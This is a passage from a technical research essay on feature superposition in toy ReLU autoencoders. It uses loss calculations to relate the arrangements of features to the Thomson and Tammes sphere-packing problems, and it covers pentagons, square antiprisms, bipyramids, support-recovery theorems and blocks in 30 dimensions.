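A different loss can remove the limit on N. The post *alternative models of superposition* describes a toy model whose loss counts errors only in the outputs of active features, and reports that dozens of features then fit into two dimensions. The post is based on about 30 hours of work and says its findings are not confident, but the result is what we would expect from the one-active loss. When only one feature is active, this loss ignores the false signals in all the other outputs, so any number of unit directions has a one-active loss of zero. Crowding affects the loss only when two features are active together.

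## Negative biases and the Tammes problem

A bias negative enough to remove the interference from a feature's nearest neighbour also removes the interference from all the others. The loss then depends only on the distance between the closest pair of features, so minimising it is a Tammes problem rather than a Thomson problem.

### The loss when the bias removes all interference

Let c be the largest cosine between any two of N directions in m dimensions, with 0 ≤ c < 1. Suppose all the directions have squared length a and all the outputs have bias b. When one feature is active with value x, the output of any other feature is at most acx + b before the ReLU. Since x is at most 1, the bias b = −ac is just enough to keep all the other outputs at zero.

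The active feature's own output is then a(x − c) when x is above c, and 0 otherwise. In loss units, where omitting a feature costs 1, its expected error is

3∫(x − a·max(0, x − c))² dx = 1 − a(1 − c)²(2 + c) + a²(1 − c)³

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The second term comes from the integral of x(x − c) between c and 1, which is (1 − c)²(2 + c)/6, and the third from the integral of (x − c)², which is (1 − c)³/3. The expression is quadratic in a, and its minimum is at

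a = (2 + c)/(2(1 − c))

Substituting this value leaves 1 − (1 − c)(2 + c)²/4. The product (1 − c)(2 + c)² expands to 4 − 3c² − c³, so the error per feature is

c²(3 + c)/4

in loss units, or c²(3 + c)/12 as a plain mean squared error.

This error depends on the arrangement only through c, and it grows with c. For a given N and m, the best arrangement is therefore the Tammes solution, which has the smallest possible c. Minimizing a Riesz energy becomes the same problem only in the limit as the exponent goes to infinity.

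The derivation gives every feature the same length and the same bias. Large trained models come close to this when all features are equally frequent. In networks with 10,000 features, *Emergent phases of superposition* found that all features had nearly equal lengths and biases once the hidden layer was wide enough to represent them all. In narrower layers, the same was true of the features the network represented.

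If each feature can have its own bias, a feature farther from its neighbours can have a less negative one, and the loss depends on every feature's distance to its nearest neighbour. Some Tammes solutions contain rattlers, which are points that can move slightly without reducing the smallest distance between points. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) reports rattlers in 31 of the 182 cases with a known solution. The Tammes problem doesn't determine a rattler's exact position, but a network with separate biases could lower its loss by moving the rattler away from its neighbours.

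### Some interference is worth keeping

For the regular pentagon, c is cos 72°, or 0.309. With unit lengths and zero biases, its one-active loss is 0.955. Suppressing interference completely reduces the loss to 5 × 0.079 = 0.395. But the lowest loss for a pentagon, calculated from the potential of Chen and colleagues, is 0.237. The bias that achieves it cancels a neighbour's interference only when the neighbour's value is below about two thirds, so a neighbour with the value 1 still produces a false output of 0.14.

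Complete suppression is never optimal when c is positive. Suppose the bias is slightly weaker, so that a feature produces an output once its value exceeds c − δ instead of c. The recovered signal lowers the loss by about 3c(2 + c)δ/4 per feature. The interference that gets through is small and rare, because only a neighbour's largest values push it above the threshold. It adds a loss proportional to δ³, which is smaller than the gain when δ is small enough.

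The best δ depends on the number of neighbours. If a direction has k neighbours, all with the cosine c, then for large k

δ ≈ c(1 − c)/√(k(2 + c))

With more neighbours, the same leak causes errors in more outputs, so the best bias comes closer to suppressing everything. The table compares four symmetrical arrangements. Its losses follow from the exact potential, but only those for the optimal pentagon and hexagon are published values.

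| Arrangement | Largest cosine c | Neighbours at c | Loss at length 1, bias 0 | Loss with complete suppression | Loss at best common length and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.309 | 2 | 0.955 | 0.395 | 0.237 |
| Hexagon | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.31 | 0.867 |
| Icosahedron | 0.447 | 5 | 12 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| 240 directions in eight dimensions (shortest vectors of the E8 lattice) | 0.5 | 56 | 3,360 | 52.5 | 49.3 |

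Allowing some leakage, rather than suppressing it completely, lowers the loss by 40% for the pentagon but by only 6% for the eight-dimensional arrangement. So the Tammes problem is a poor approximation for the pentagon and a fairly good one for a direction with dozens of equally close neighbours.

The last row also shows how much the bias affects the number of features. With unit lengths and zero biases, each of the 240 directions has interference of 14, far more than the loss of 1 from leaving a feature out. With complete suppression, the loss per feature is only 0.22. A cross-polytope in eight dimensions represents 16 features perfectly, which reduces the total loss by 16 compared with representing nothing, while the 240 directions reduce it by 187.5.

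Between these two extremes, the network minimises something that resembles both sphere problems. Suppose an output responds only when its own feature exceeds a threshold r. For a fixed length and bias, two directions with cosine t then add

2a²(t − r)³/t

to the loss if t is above r, and nothing otherwise. This is still a sum over pairs, as in the Thomson problem, but it includes only pairs closer than a certain angle. Raising r from 0 narrows that angle from 90° until, at r = c, no pair contributes and only the loss of signal remains. For the best pentagon, r is 0.206 and the angle is about 78°.

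The network solves neither the Thomson problem nor the Tammes problem exactly. In the plane, regular polygons solve both problems, so the shape alone cannot distinguish them, but the number of corners can. With enough features, the polygon with the greatest saving is a pentagon at unit length and zero bias, a hexagon under complete suppression, and a heptagon when the length and bias are free.

Some networks have a loss that leads more directly to the Tammes problem. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector for each class, and late in training these vectors often spread out into a regular pattern, which is called neural collapse. The ideal patterns, called softmax codes, maximise the separation of each vector from all the others taken together, whereas the Tammes problem considers them one pair at a time. *Generalized Neural Collapse* proves that the two problems are equivalent in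 two dimensions, or when there are at most m + 1 classes in m dimensions, and conjectures that this holds in general. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) proves the conjecture for m + 2 to 2m classes.

In that range, many codes tie, just as many arrangements of features have zero one-active loss. The classifier's actual loss breaks the tie, and which code has the lowest loss depends on a temperature parameter. So even where training reduces to the Tammes problem in the limit, solving that problem may not determine the final arrangement.

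### Features that are only 0 or 1

Complete suppression has a cost because it removes weak signals along with the interference. If every active feature has the value 1, there are no weak signals to lose. Set

a = 1/(1 − c) and b = −c/(1 − c)

The active feature's output is a + b = 1, and every other output is at most ac + b = 0. The reconstruction is therefore exact for any set of distinct directions, regular or not, as long as only one feature is active.

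The number of features doesn't matter, just as the number of training inputs didn't matter when Henighan and colleagues' networks memorised them. A hundred directions evenly spaced around a circle have c = 0.998, so they need a squared length of about 507 and a bias of about −506. But this works only if the feature values are exact, since a feature with the value 0.998 would produce no output.

So the one-active loss does not favour any arrangement of binary features over another. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of what individual neurons in language models respond to, distinguishes two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when one of two features is active and the network has to tell which. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are active and the network has to recognise both. Binary features can avoid alternating interference completely, so only simultaneous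 interference remains. Some features avoid that too because they are never active together. For example, the phrases "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end at the same word.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also argues that simultaneous interference is the main factor in whether a network uses superposition. The benefit of representing a feature and the harm from alternating interference are both proportional to p, while the harm from simultaneous interference is proportional to p². This explains why superposition increases as features become rarer. For continuous values, however, alternating interference still matters, because its harm remains a fixed fraction of the benefit however small p becomes, and for rare features that fraction determines how many are worth representing.

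The difference between binary and continuous features also matters when many are active together. For layers much wider than needed to represent every feature, *Emergent phases of superposition* derives a loss that is, to leading order, proportional to the variance of the active values. Binary features all have the same value when active, so this variance is zero and only smaller terms remain.

### Two active features in a pentagon

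A model that arranges five binary features in a pentagon reconstructs any single active feature exactly if each feature vector has squared length 1.447 and the bias is −0.447. If two neighbouring features are active, each adds to the other's output, so both outputs are 1.447 instead of 1. The other three outputs are correctly 0.

The result is much worse when the two active features are not neighbours and their directions are 144° apart. Each one's value before the ReLU is 1.447 × (1 − 0.809) − 0.447, which is negative, so its output is 0. The inactive feature halfway between them receives 0.447 from each, so its output after the bias is 0.447.

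This false output depends on three directions, because the interference from two active features adds up before the bias and ReLU act on it. Either active feature alone would have produced no false output. With a negative bias, the loss from two active features is therefore not a sum over pairs, so neither the Thomson problem nor the Tammes problem describes it.

### When a bias can recover the active features

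In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study which sets of directions let a network identify several active binary features at once. They keep the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b) but require only that the output be positive for every active feature and zero for every inactive one, which is called support recovery. The restriction to values of 0 and 1 matters because the network could not distinguish a feature with a very small value from interference.

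The set of directions is called a dictionary, and the recovery problem has two versions. In the worst-case version, one bias vector has to work for every set of at most k active features. In the random version, each feature is active independently with probability p, and recovery has to succeed with high probability.

The worst case has an exact criterion. When feature i is inactive, its bias must cancel the k largest positive inner products, in case those neighbours are all active. When feature i is active, its output must stay positive even if the k − 1 other active features are the ones that reduce it most. A suitable bias exists if and only if, for every feature i,

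(sum of the k largest positive inner products) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative ones, without their signs) < |w_i|²

For k = 1, the condition only requires the inner product of any two directions to be less than 1, which is true for all distinct unit vectors. For k = 2, the pentagon's sum is 0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 = 1.427, which is greater than 1, so no bias works for every pair.

An equilateral triangle passes the test for k = 2, because its sum is only 0.5. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by assigning red, green and blue to the three directions. A plane can represent every colour that mixes at most two of the three. If all three are allowed, a dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with components (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same position, because equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel.

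An antipodal pair fails for k = 2 because its two directions cancel when both features are active. Arrangements with no loss when only one feature is active can therefore be among the worst when any two features may be active together. The triangle is better than antipodal pairs by this criterion, although it has a higher loss for continuous features at low density.

For larger dictionaries, the size of an inner product matters as well as its sign. The coherence, the largest |t| of any pair, is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) for n directions in m dimensions. This limit, the Welch bound, follows from the minimum frame potential n²/m. Subtracting the n self-terms and dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) as the smallest possible average of t², and the largest t² cannot be below the average. Only equiangular tight frames, in which |t| is the same for every pair, reach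 the bound.

### How many active features the theorems allow

Ivanitskiy and colleagues derive the following rates for n features in m dimensions. "Order" means up to a constant factor.

| Dictionary | Active features | Number that a bias can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Unit length, tight, coherence well below 1/log n | random | order m/log n on average |
| Random directions with independent Gaussian entries | any set | at least order √(m/log n), with high probability |
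| Equiangular tight frame, n > m + 1 | any set | order √m |

Random and worst-case sets of active features have different size limits because their interference adds up differently. In a good dictionary, a typical inner product is around 1/√m. If k active features all interfere in the same direction, their total is about k/√m, which has to stay below a constant, so k can be at most of order √m. For a random set, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the total is about √(k/m). This total has to stay small in all n outputs at once, which lowers the limit on k from order m to order m/log n.

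For random sets, the bias is set halfway between the values for an inactive and an active feature, with a correction for the average interference. For a tight frame of unit directions that sum to zero, this gives every feature the same bias, −1/2 + p. Doubling the outputs then brings the outputs of active features close to 1.

The exact condition for a tight frame of unit directions is

pn ≤ m × [1/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6]

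where pn is the average number of active features, μ is the coherence and ε is the permitted probability of failure. The constants are cautious. With 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem would allow an average of only about 3.6 active features, even if the coherence were as low as the Welch bound.

Random directions can do much better than this. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, find the sharp threshold for a Gaussian dictionary with exactly k active features chosen at random. To leading order, recovery needs

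m = k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(n − k)))²

For the same 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, this gives about 21 active features, although the formula is exact only in the limit of large k.

Regularity does help in the worst case. An equiangular tight frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions has |t| = 1/7 for every pair. By the exact criterion, it can recover any three active features, because 3/7 + 2/7 is below 1, but not any four, because 4/7 + 3/7 equals 1. Many larger sets of active features can still be recovered, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an example with six. A cross-polytope also has 50 directions in 25 dimensions and zero one-active loss, but it can guarantee recovery of only one active feature, because two features in opposite directions cancel.

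These theorems show that a suitable bias exists for a given dictionary. Their conditions on coherence and tightness are sufficient but not necessary for recovery, and even the exact worst-case criterion does not predict which dictionary gradient descent will produce. Training also minimises the average squared error, which gives little weight to rare failures that would violate a worst-case guarantee. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that trained toy models often have the properties their theorems use, including small, nearly equal negative biases and, in some cases, nearly equiangular directions. But many dictionaries, including random ones, share those properties, and Shi and colleagues note that geometric bounds limit the possible arrangements without predicting which one training selects.

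## Seven and eight features in three dimensions

*The Geometry of Point Particles* reports from numerical work that, beyond six points, the Thomson and Tammes problems have exactly the same solution on an ordinary sphere only at twelve points, where both give the icosahedron. At eight points, both solutions are square antiprisms, but with different heights. At seven, the solutions are different shapes. So eight features can show whether minimizing the network's loss gives the same type of shape as the sphere problems, and seven can show which problem's solution it matches.

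The losses below come from applying Chen and colleagues' exact potential to each arrangement. Only the pentagon's loss is a published value.

### Why the antiprism beats the cube

Each corner of a cube has three neighbours at an angle of 70.5° (t = 1/3), two on the same horizontal face and one directly above or below. With unit lengths and zero biases, the 24 ordered pairs of neighbours give a loss of 24 × 1/9 = 2.667.

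Turning the bottom face by 45° makes the cube into an antiprism. Each upper corner now has two nearest lower corners, each with t = 0.138, instead of one directly below it. The squares of these two values add up to 0.038, compared with 0.111 before the turn, and the total loss falls to 2.083.

Changing the height lowers the loss a little more. Let q be the squared distance of each square from the centre of the sphere. Kryvonos and colleagues list the four inner products that occur in an antiprism, and only two of them can be positive near the best heights. Neighbours on the same square have t = q, and the nearest corners of the other square have t = (1 − q)/√2 − q. Each direction has two neighbours of each kind, so the loss is

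16 [q² + ((1 − q)/√2 − q)²]

In the Tammes solution the two inner products are equal, at q = (2√2 − 1)/7 = 0.2612, so every direction has four neighbours at 74.86°. The loss is 32 × 0.2612² = 2.183. The Thomson solution has q = 0.3141 and a loss of 2.046. The lowest loss in the family is 2.044, at q = 0.308.

| Arrangement, with eight features available | Length 1, bias 0 | Best length, bias 0 | Complete suppression | Best length and bias |
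|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octahedron, two omitted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pentagonal bipyramid, one omitted | **1.955** | 1.802 | 1.395 | 1.237 |
| Cube | 2.667 | 2 | 0.741 | 0.498 |
| Antiprism, Thomson height | 2.046 | **1.629** | 0.654 | 0.394 |
| Antiprism, Tammes height | 2.183 | 1.715 | **0.445** | **0.308** |

Here, all the corners of a cube or antiprism have the same length and the same bias. In the bipyramid, only the five ring features change, because the two poles already have zero one-active loss. "Complete suppression" means a bias just negative enough to remove all interference.

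The antiprism beats the cube in every column, so both sphere problems rank the two correctly. But with unit lengths and zero biases, the network achieves a lower loss by storing fewer than eight features. An octahedron that omits two features has a lower loss than any antiprism, and a pentagonal bipyramid that omits one has a slightly lower loss still.

Even without biases, shortening the directions to a squared length of about 0.80 is enough to bring the antiprism's loss down to 1.63, below the losses of the octahedron and the bipyramid. Biases make the advantage much larger. With the best length (1.165) and bias (−0.267), the Tammes antiprism represents all eight features at a total loss of 0.308, less than a third of the loss from omitting one feature.

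### The height of the antiprism

The Thomson height is better when the biases are zero, and the Tammes height is better once the biases can adjust. If the height can vary too, the best antiprism with unit lengths and zero biases has its squares 0.555 from the centre, close to the Thomson value of 0.560. With the best length and bias, the distance is 0.518, much closer to the Tammes value of 0.511.

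We can use Riesz energies to measure the size of this change. Kryvonos and colleagues derive an equation for the best height at each exponent s. They also have a computer-assisted proof that an antiprism is optimal for every s ≥ 0, although they have checked it in Lean only for s = 0, s = 1 and sufficiently large s. By their equation, a height of 0.555 corresponds to s of about 2.3, and 0.518 to s of around 40. Adjusting the bias therefore has the same effect on the shape as replacing a long-range repulsion with a very short-range one.

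The correspondence applies only to the antiprism's height. The ReLU loss is not a Riesz energy, and no theorem rules out a different arrangement of eight directions with a lower loss.

### Seven points: a ring of five or two triangles

Shen gives the exact energy of the Thomson solution, the pentagonal bipyramid:

1/2 + 5√2 + 5√(1 + 2/√5) = 14.453

The first term is the energy between the poles, the second is from the ten pairs of a pole and a ring point, and the third is from the ring. The second term is almost half the total. The corresponding term in the network's loss is zero because the poles are perpendicular to the ring. With unit lengths and zero biases, the one-active loss is that of the pentagon alone, 0.955.

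The Tammes solution for seven points has one point at the pole and two triangles at heights of 0.210 and −0.688. Twelve pairs are at the minimum angle of 77.87°, whose cosine is 0.2101, and all other pairs are more than 90° apart. Its Coulomb energy is 14.510, 0.4% above the bipyramid's. With unit lengths and zero biases, its loss is 24 × 0.2101² = 1.060, which is higher than the loss of 1 from placing six features in an octahedron and omitting the seventh.

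Adjusting the heights of the two triangles lowers that figure to about 0.98, still above the bipyramid's 0.955. So without biases, the ReLU energy is lower for the bipyramid, as the Thomson energy is.

To include the biases, let every direction have squared length a and every output have bias −ra. The formula for regular polygons carries over if k, the average number of neighbours, replaces the polygon's two. The loss per feature at the best length is

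1 − P²/(4Q), with P = (1 − r)²(2 + r) and Q = (1 − r)³ + k(c − r)³/c

For the Tammes arrangement, c = 0.2101 and k = 24/7. The best threshold is about r = 0.153, which gives P = 1.545 and Q = 0.611. The squared length is P/(2Q) = 1.265, so the length is 1.12 and the bias is −0.19. The loss is 0.0233 per feature, or 0.163 for all seven.

In the bipyramid, the five features in the ring have c = 0.309 and k = 2, and their loss is the same as the pentagon's, 0.237. The two features at the poles add no loss.

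| Arrangement of seven features | Length 1, bias 0 | Best length, bias 0 | Complete suppression | Best length and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagonal bipyramid (Thomson) | **0.955** | **0.802** | 0.395 | 0.237 |
| One pole and two triangles (Tammes) | 1.060 | 0.920 | **0.248** | **0.163** |

The order reverses only when the biases can change. The bipyramid has fewer interfering pairs than the Tammes arrangement, five instead of twelve, but the interference in each is stronger. With zero biases, the bipyramid does better because it has fewer interfering pairs. Once the biases can adjust, the strongest interference matters more than the number of pairs. The Tammes arrangement then does better because it needs a smaller bias, and this benefit outweighs the bipyramid's advantage of representing the features at its two poles perfectly.

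The comparison even favours the bipyramid slightly, because its ring and poles have different lengths and biases, while the Tammes features all share one length and one bias. With a single length and bias for all seven features, the bipyramid's loss would be 0.300.

Shen also claims to have proved that the pentagonal bipyramid has the lowest Lennard-Jones energy of any cluster of seven particles. Under this energy, particles attract at long range and repel at short range. The particles are free to move in space, and the bipyramid is flatter than on the sphere. Shen concludes that the fivefold order is "not tied to either interaction". But it does depend on the interaction to some extent, because a steep enough Riesz energy on the sphere is lower for the two triangles, as is the one-active loss with adjustable biases.

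### The bipyramid's ring can buckle

The bipyramid with the best lengths and biases is not even a local minimum of the one-active loss. No small movement within the plane improves a pentagon, but in three dimensions its points can also move up and down, which increases the angles between neighbours.

Raising one ring point by 0.10, lowering its two neighbours by 0.081, and raising the other two by 0.031 reduces the ring's interference by about 0.009. Some ring points are then less than 90° from a pole, so they interfere with its output. Tilting each pole by a few degrees and giving it a bias of −0.04 or −0.05, with a slightly longer direction to compensate, keeps the poles' combined loss to about 0.004. The total loss falls from 0.237 to 0.232.

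If the poles' biases stay at zero, the same buckling adds more interference at the poles than it removes from the ring. Chen and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with squares.

So for very sparse data, gradient descent should be able to leave the bipyramid. The calculation does not establish where it would go, although the Tammes arrangement has a considerably lower loss than the bipyramid.

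### When two features are active

The bipyramid's poles are perpendicular to its ring, which gives it an advantage that the one-active loss leaves out. Ten of the 21 pairs of features combine a pole feature with a ring feature. When both features in such a pair are active, no output receives a signal from both, so the error is the sum of the errors that each would cause alone.

No two directions in the Tammes arrangement are perpendicular. Nine pairs have inner products between −0.43 and −0.85, so when both features in such a pair are active, each weakens the other's signal. A negative bias removes false signals from inactive outputs, but it can only weaken these true signals further. The bipyramid has six pairs with negative inner products, which are the two poles and the five pairs of non-adjacent directions in the ring.

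The two-active loss, which leaves out the factor of 3 used for the one-active loss, measures the total effect.

| Arrangement of seven features | Two-active loss at length 1, bias 0 | Two-active loss at the best lengths and biases for one active feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagonal bipyramid | 3.21 | 2.94 |
| One pole and two triangles | 3.73 | 3.24 |

The bipyramid is better in both columns. Much of its advantage comes from its ten perpendicular pairs, which together contribute only 0.16 at the best lengths and biases.

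The density p therefore determines which arrangement has the lower total loss. In the same units as the two-active loss, the Tammes arrangement's one-active advantage is (0.237 − 0.163)/3, or about 0.025, and the bipyramid's two-active advantage is 0.29. Inputs with a particular pair of active features are p/(1 − p) times as common as inputs with a particular single active feature, so the two advantages balance when p/(1 − p) is about 0.084, or p is about 0.08. The Tammes arrangement should have the lower loss below that density, and the bipyramid above it.

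This estimate is rough because the best lengths and biases also change with density, and because it ignores inputs with three or more active features. These are only about 1.4% of inputs at p = 0.08, but their errors can be large.

Inputs with two active features also make it harder for the ring to buckle. Buckling lowers the loss only if the poles can have negative biases, but when both poles are active, the stronger one's output is already too low, and a negative bias lowers it further. At any non-zero density there should therefore be a small barrier around the bipyramid, and the ring points would have to move up or down by roughly p before the loss began to fall. Noisy updates could easily cross this barrier at p = 0.01, but at p = 0.1 it might be enough to keep the network at the bipyramid.

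### What a training run could distinguish

There appears to be no published training run with three hidden dimensions and seven or eight features. The polygon experiments of Chen and colleagues use two hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues show a run with three, but it has six features in two correlated sets and ends in an octahedron, which solves both the Thomson problem and the spherical code problem for six points.

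The closest evidence comes from larger networks, in which Elhage and colleagues interpret some features as parts of pentagonal bipyramids. In each bipyramid, five features have a dimensionality of 2/5 and two have 1/2, instead of all seven having 3/7. But any pentagon and any antipodal pair in perpendicular subspaces would give the same values, and in a layer with many dimensions, nothing identifies a particular pentagon and pair as one solid. Elhage and colleagues treat their detailed classification of shapes as tentative, as Shi and colleagues point out. The same networks have features near 3/8, the value for an antiprism, but that value can't be used to tell the Thomson height from the Tammes height.

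Training a small network would give a clearer answer and should not be difficult, since Elhage and colleagues found three hidden dimensions much easier to optimise than two. At low density, a bipyramid would have two features with length 1 and no bias, and five with length 1.17 and bias −0.28. In a Tammes arrangement, all seven features would have lengths near 1.12 and biases near −0.19, with dimensionalities of about 0.39, 0.42 and 0.45. A run could also end in an octahedron with a dead seventh feature, just as six features in a plane can end in a pentagon with a dead sixth. The experiment would therefore need many random starts, at densities on both sides of 0.08, to distinguish the arrangement with the lowest loss from the one training reaches most easily.

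## Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found the antiprism and the pentagon in much larger networks. They trained autoencoders with 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 hidden dimensions, and varied the sparsity from one network to the next. The shapes they found led to the comparison with the Thomson problem.

### Plateaus and fractions

"Toy Models of Superposition" first plots m/‖W‖², where m is the number of dimensions and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all 400 feature directions. If represented features have length 1 and the rest have length 0, ‖W‖² counts the represented features, and the ratio is the number of dimensions per feature. The ratio falls as the features become sparser, but it levels off at 1 and at 1/2. At 1/2 the directions form antipodal pairs, and this plateau covers a wide range of sparsity.

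Different arrangements of features can produce the plateau at 1. With dense data the ReLU rarely changes its input, so the network is nearly linear, and a linear network does equally well with any W whose 30 rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Such a matrix has ‖W‖² = 30 whether it stores 30 features perfectly or spreads all 400 over short, overlapping directions.

The second measurement was the dimensionality D_i of each feature. Omitted features had a value of 0, and the other values clustered at fractions that Elhage and colleagues identified with geometric arrangements: 3/4 with tetrahedra, 2/3 with triangles, 1/2 with antipodal pairs, 2/5 with pentagons and 3/8 with square antiprisms.

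"Toy Models of Superposition" reports no plateaus at 2/5 or 3/8 in its first plot, probably because that plot depends on the lengths of the feature directions. If all the directions in a block grow by the same factor, D_i stays the same but ‖W‖² increases. At the best lengths for very sparse data, the five directions of a pentagon have a total squared length of 6.85 in two dimensions, so the ratio of dimensions to squared length is 0.29 instead of the 0.40 that unit lengths would give. The best lengths also change with density, which would turn a plateau into a slope.

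### Two arguments for the Thomson problem

Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons to think of these shapes as Thomson solutions. One was that the shapes included the antiprism, which is a much less familiar way to place eight points on a sphere than the cube. The antiprism is known mainly from molecular geometry, where it appears because it solves the Thomson problem.

The other reason involved solutions whose corners are not all alike. Five charges, for example, form a triangular bipyramid. Points at dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2 occurred together, matching the bipyramid's triangle and its pair of poles respectively. There was no cluster at 3/5, the dimensionality each feature would have if five features shared three dimensions equally.

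The antiprism is weak evidence for Coulomb's law in particular, because many kinds of repulsion would produce it. It also solves the Tammes problem, and it gives the network a lower one-active loss than the cube does, with or without biases.

The bipyramid is weaker evidence still. As with the pentagonal bipyramids, separate triangles and pairs in perpendicular subspaces would give the same values.

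Both arguments also use solutions on the ordinary sphere, although the network's directions lie on a sphere in 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues noticed this difficulty and suggested that solutions in higher dimensions, like many in three dimensions, might often be tegum products, built from shapes with one, two or three dimensions.

### What charges do in higher dimensions

Ballinger and colleagues provide a way to check this suggestion. In d dimensions they used the energy 1/r^(d−2), the natural extension of Coulomb's law, and ran gradient descent at least 1,000 times from random starts for each case with up to 64 points. Their results are numerical evidence, not proofs.

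With d + 2 to 2d points in d dimensions, every angle can be 90° or more only if the points split into mutually perpendicular blocks. Arrangements of slightly more than 2d points sometimes keep this block structure. For example, nine charges in four dimensions form a regular pentagon and two antipodal pairs, all mutually perpendicular. Gradient descent reaches this arrangement unusually slowly because the pentagon's points can move out of their plane in four independent ways that change the energy only at fourth order. The same kind of movement lets the ring of a pentagonal bipyramid buckle in the autoencoder.

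For ten charges in four dimensions, two perpendicular pentagons have exactly the same energy as the midpoints of the edges of a four-dimensional simplex. The midpoints do not split into blocks, but their dimensionality is 4/10, the same as a pentagon's 2/5. A cluster at 2/5 therefore does not by itself show that the features form pentagons.

Splitting seems to stop with 2d + 2 charges in six or more dimensions. The best arrangement found is a regular simplex plus the point opposite each of its corners. In 30 dimensions, this gives 62 points in 31 antipodal pairs, no two of which are perpendicular. Beyond this size, Ballinger and colleagues report in their overview of the results that "all structure rapidly vanishes." Nothing in the overview suggests that charges in 30 dimensions would form pentagons.

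The network's one-active loss does not favour blocks either, once the lengths and biases can adjust. The losses in this table follow from the potential of Chen and colleagues and are not published results. Features in the same block share one length and one bias.

| Features and dimensions | Arrangement | Length 1, bias 0 | Best length and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 4 | pentagon and two pairs | **0.96** | 0.24 |
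| 9 in 4 | conjectured Tammes solution, one block | 1.16 | **0.13** |
| 10 in 4 | two pentagons | 1.91 | 0.47 |
| 10 in 4 | midpoints of a simplex's edges, one block | **1.67** | **0.16** |
| 62 in 30 | two pentagons and 26 pairs | **1.91** | 0.47 |
| 62 in 30 | simplex and its opposite, one block | 2.07 | **0.04** |

With all 400 features, large blocks have a much lower one-active loss than small ones. The 240 shortest vectors of the E8 lattice fit into eight dimensions, so two such sets can hold every feature in 16 of the 30 dimensions, with a loss of at most 82. Fifteen pentagons represent only 75 features and leave a loss of 329. If the one-active loss decided the arrangement, small blocks would never appear.

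### Why the blocks form anyway

At p = 0.05, inputs to a network of this size have 20 active features on average, and only about one input in 40 million has exactly one. The one-active loss becomes relevant only once the features are already in perpendicular blocks, so the pair energy can help explain the shape of a block, but not why there are blocks.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that blocks help because having many features interfere at once "could be really bad" for the network. Splitting features into blocks does not reduce the total interference, however, so this explanation needs some refinement.

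Some sets of 75 unit vectors in 30 dimensions form a tight frame and add up to zero. Fifteen perpendicular pentagons are one example, but most such frames don't split into perpendicular groups. In all of these frames, each vector's inner products with the other 74 add up to −1, and the squares of those inner products add up to 1.5. The average squared interference before the bias and ReLU depends only on these two sums, so it is the same for every such frame.

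The arrangements differ in how much interference the ReLU can remove. In a pentagon, each direction has an inner product of 0.31 with two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two directions, so negative inner products account for 87% of the sum of squares. In a typical frame without blocks, the inner products are small and about equally often positive and negative, so the ReLU removes only about half of the interference from a single active feature. A slightly negative bias can remove the rest when only one feature is active, but not when small signals from several features add up.

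Blocks should therefore reduce loss at moderate densities and increase it at very low ones. The ten features in four dimensions fit this prediction. With unit lengths and zero biases, the single block has the lower one-active loss, but its two-active loss is 8.48, compared with 7.65 for two pentagons. These differences cancel at a density of about 0.09. This estimate is rough because it ignores inputs with three or more active features, but it is close to the density of 0.08 at which the pentagonal bipyramid overtakes the Tammes arrangement for seven features.

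### Which block for which density

Perpendicular blocks do not affect each other's outputs, so the network's total loss is the sum of its blocks' losses plus the loss from omitted features. With 400 features, there is always another one to store, so the best block is the one that lowers the loss most per dimension it occupies.

This would explain why Elhage and colleagues found that the total number of features hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of dimensions, and that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns.

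The table gives the saving per dimension for very sparse data, where omitting a feature adds 1 to the loss. Like the other calculations in this part, it uses the model's exact loss and is not a published result.

| Block | Dimensionality of each feature | Saving per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 1.00 |
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 2/3 | 1.50 |
| Antipodal pair | 1/2 | 2.00 |
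| Pentagon | 2/5 | 2.38 |
| Square antiprism | about 3/8 | 2.56 |
| Icosahedron | 1/4 | 3.47 |
| 240 directions in eight dimensions | 1/30 | 23.8 |

More crowded blocks save more when features are rare but lose more when several of their features are active together, so the best block gets smaller as the density rises. A pentagon saves more per dimension than an antipodal pair only when the density is below about 0.2.

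When features are dense, positive biases help explain why trained networks contain triangles. Without these biases, a triangle always seems to do worse than pairs or single features. But a triangle can combine positive biases with short directions, whose squared length is about 2/3. It then reproduces everything about its three features except their average, and the biases supply the expected value of that average. The ReLU improves on this slightly by setting negative outputs to zero.

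A coarse search over lengths and biases suggests that this is enough to make triangles better than pairs at high densities. In units of the loss from omitting a feature, a pair reduces the loss by 1.10 per dimension at p = 0.6, and a triangle reduces it by 1.07. At p = 0.7 the triangle does better, with a reduction of 1.04 compared with 1.02 for the pair. Near p = 0.8 a tetrahedron seems to do about as well as the triangle.

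So the clusters at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5 may be the best blocks for increasingly sparse data, with antipodal pairs best from roughly p = 0.2 to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. That agrees with the wide plateau at 1/2. But the margins at the dense end are only a few per cent, so training could easily leave a mixture of shapes. This comparison covers only a handful of blocks, so another shape might do better at some densities.

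### Why the dimensionalities add up to 30

In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, explained why the dimensionalities of efficiently packed features add up to the number of hidden dimensions. He used leverage scores, a standard tool in numerical linear algebra. The leverage score of feature i is

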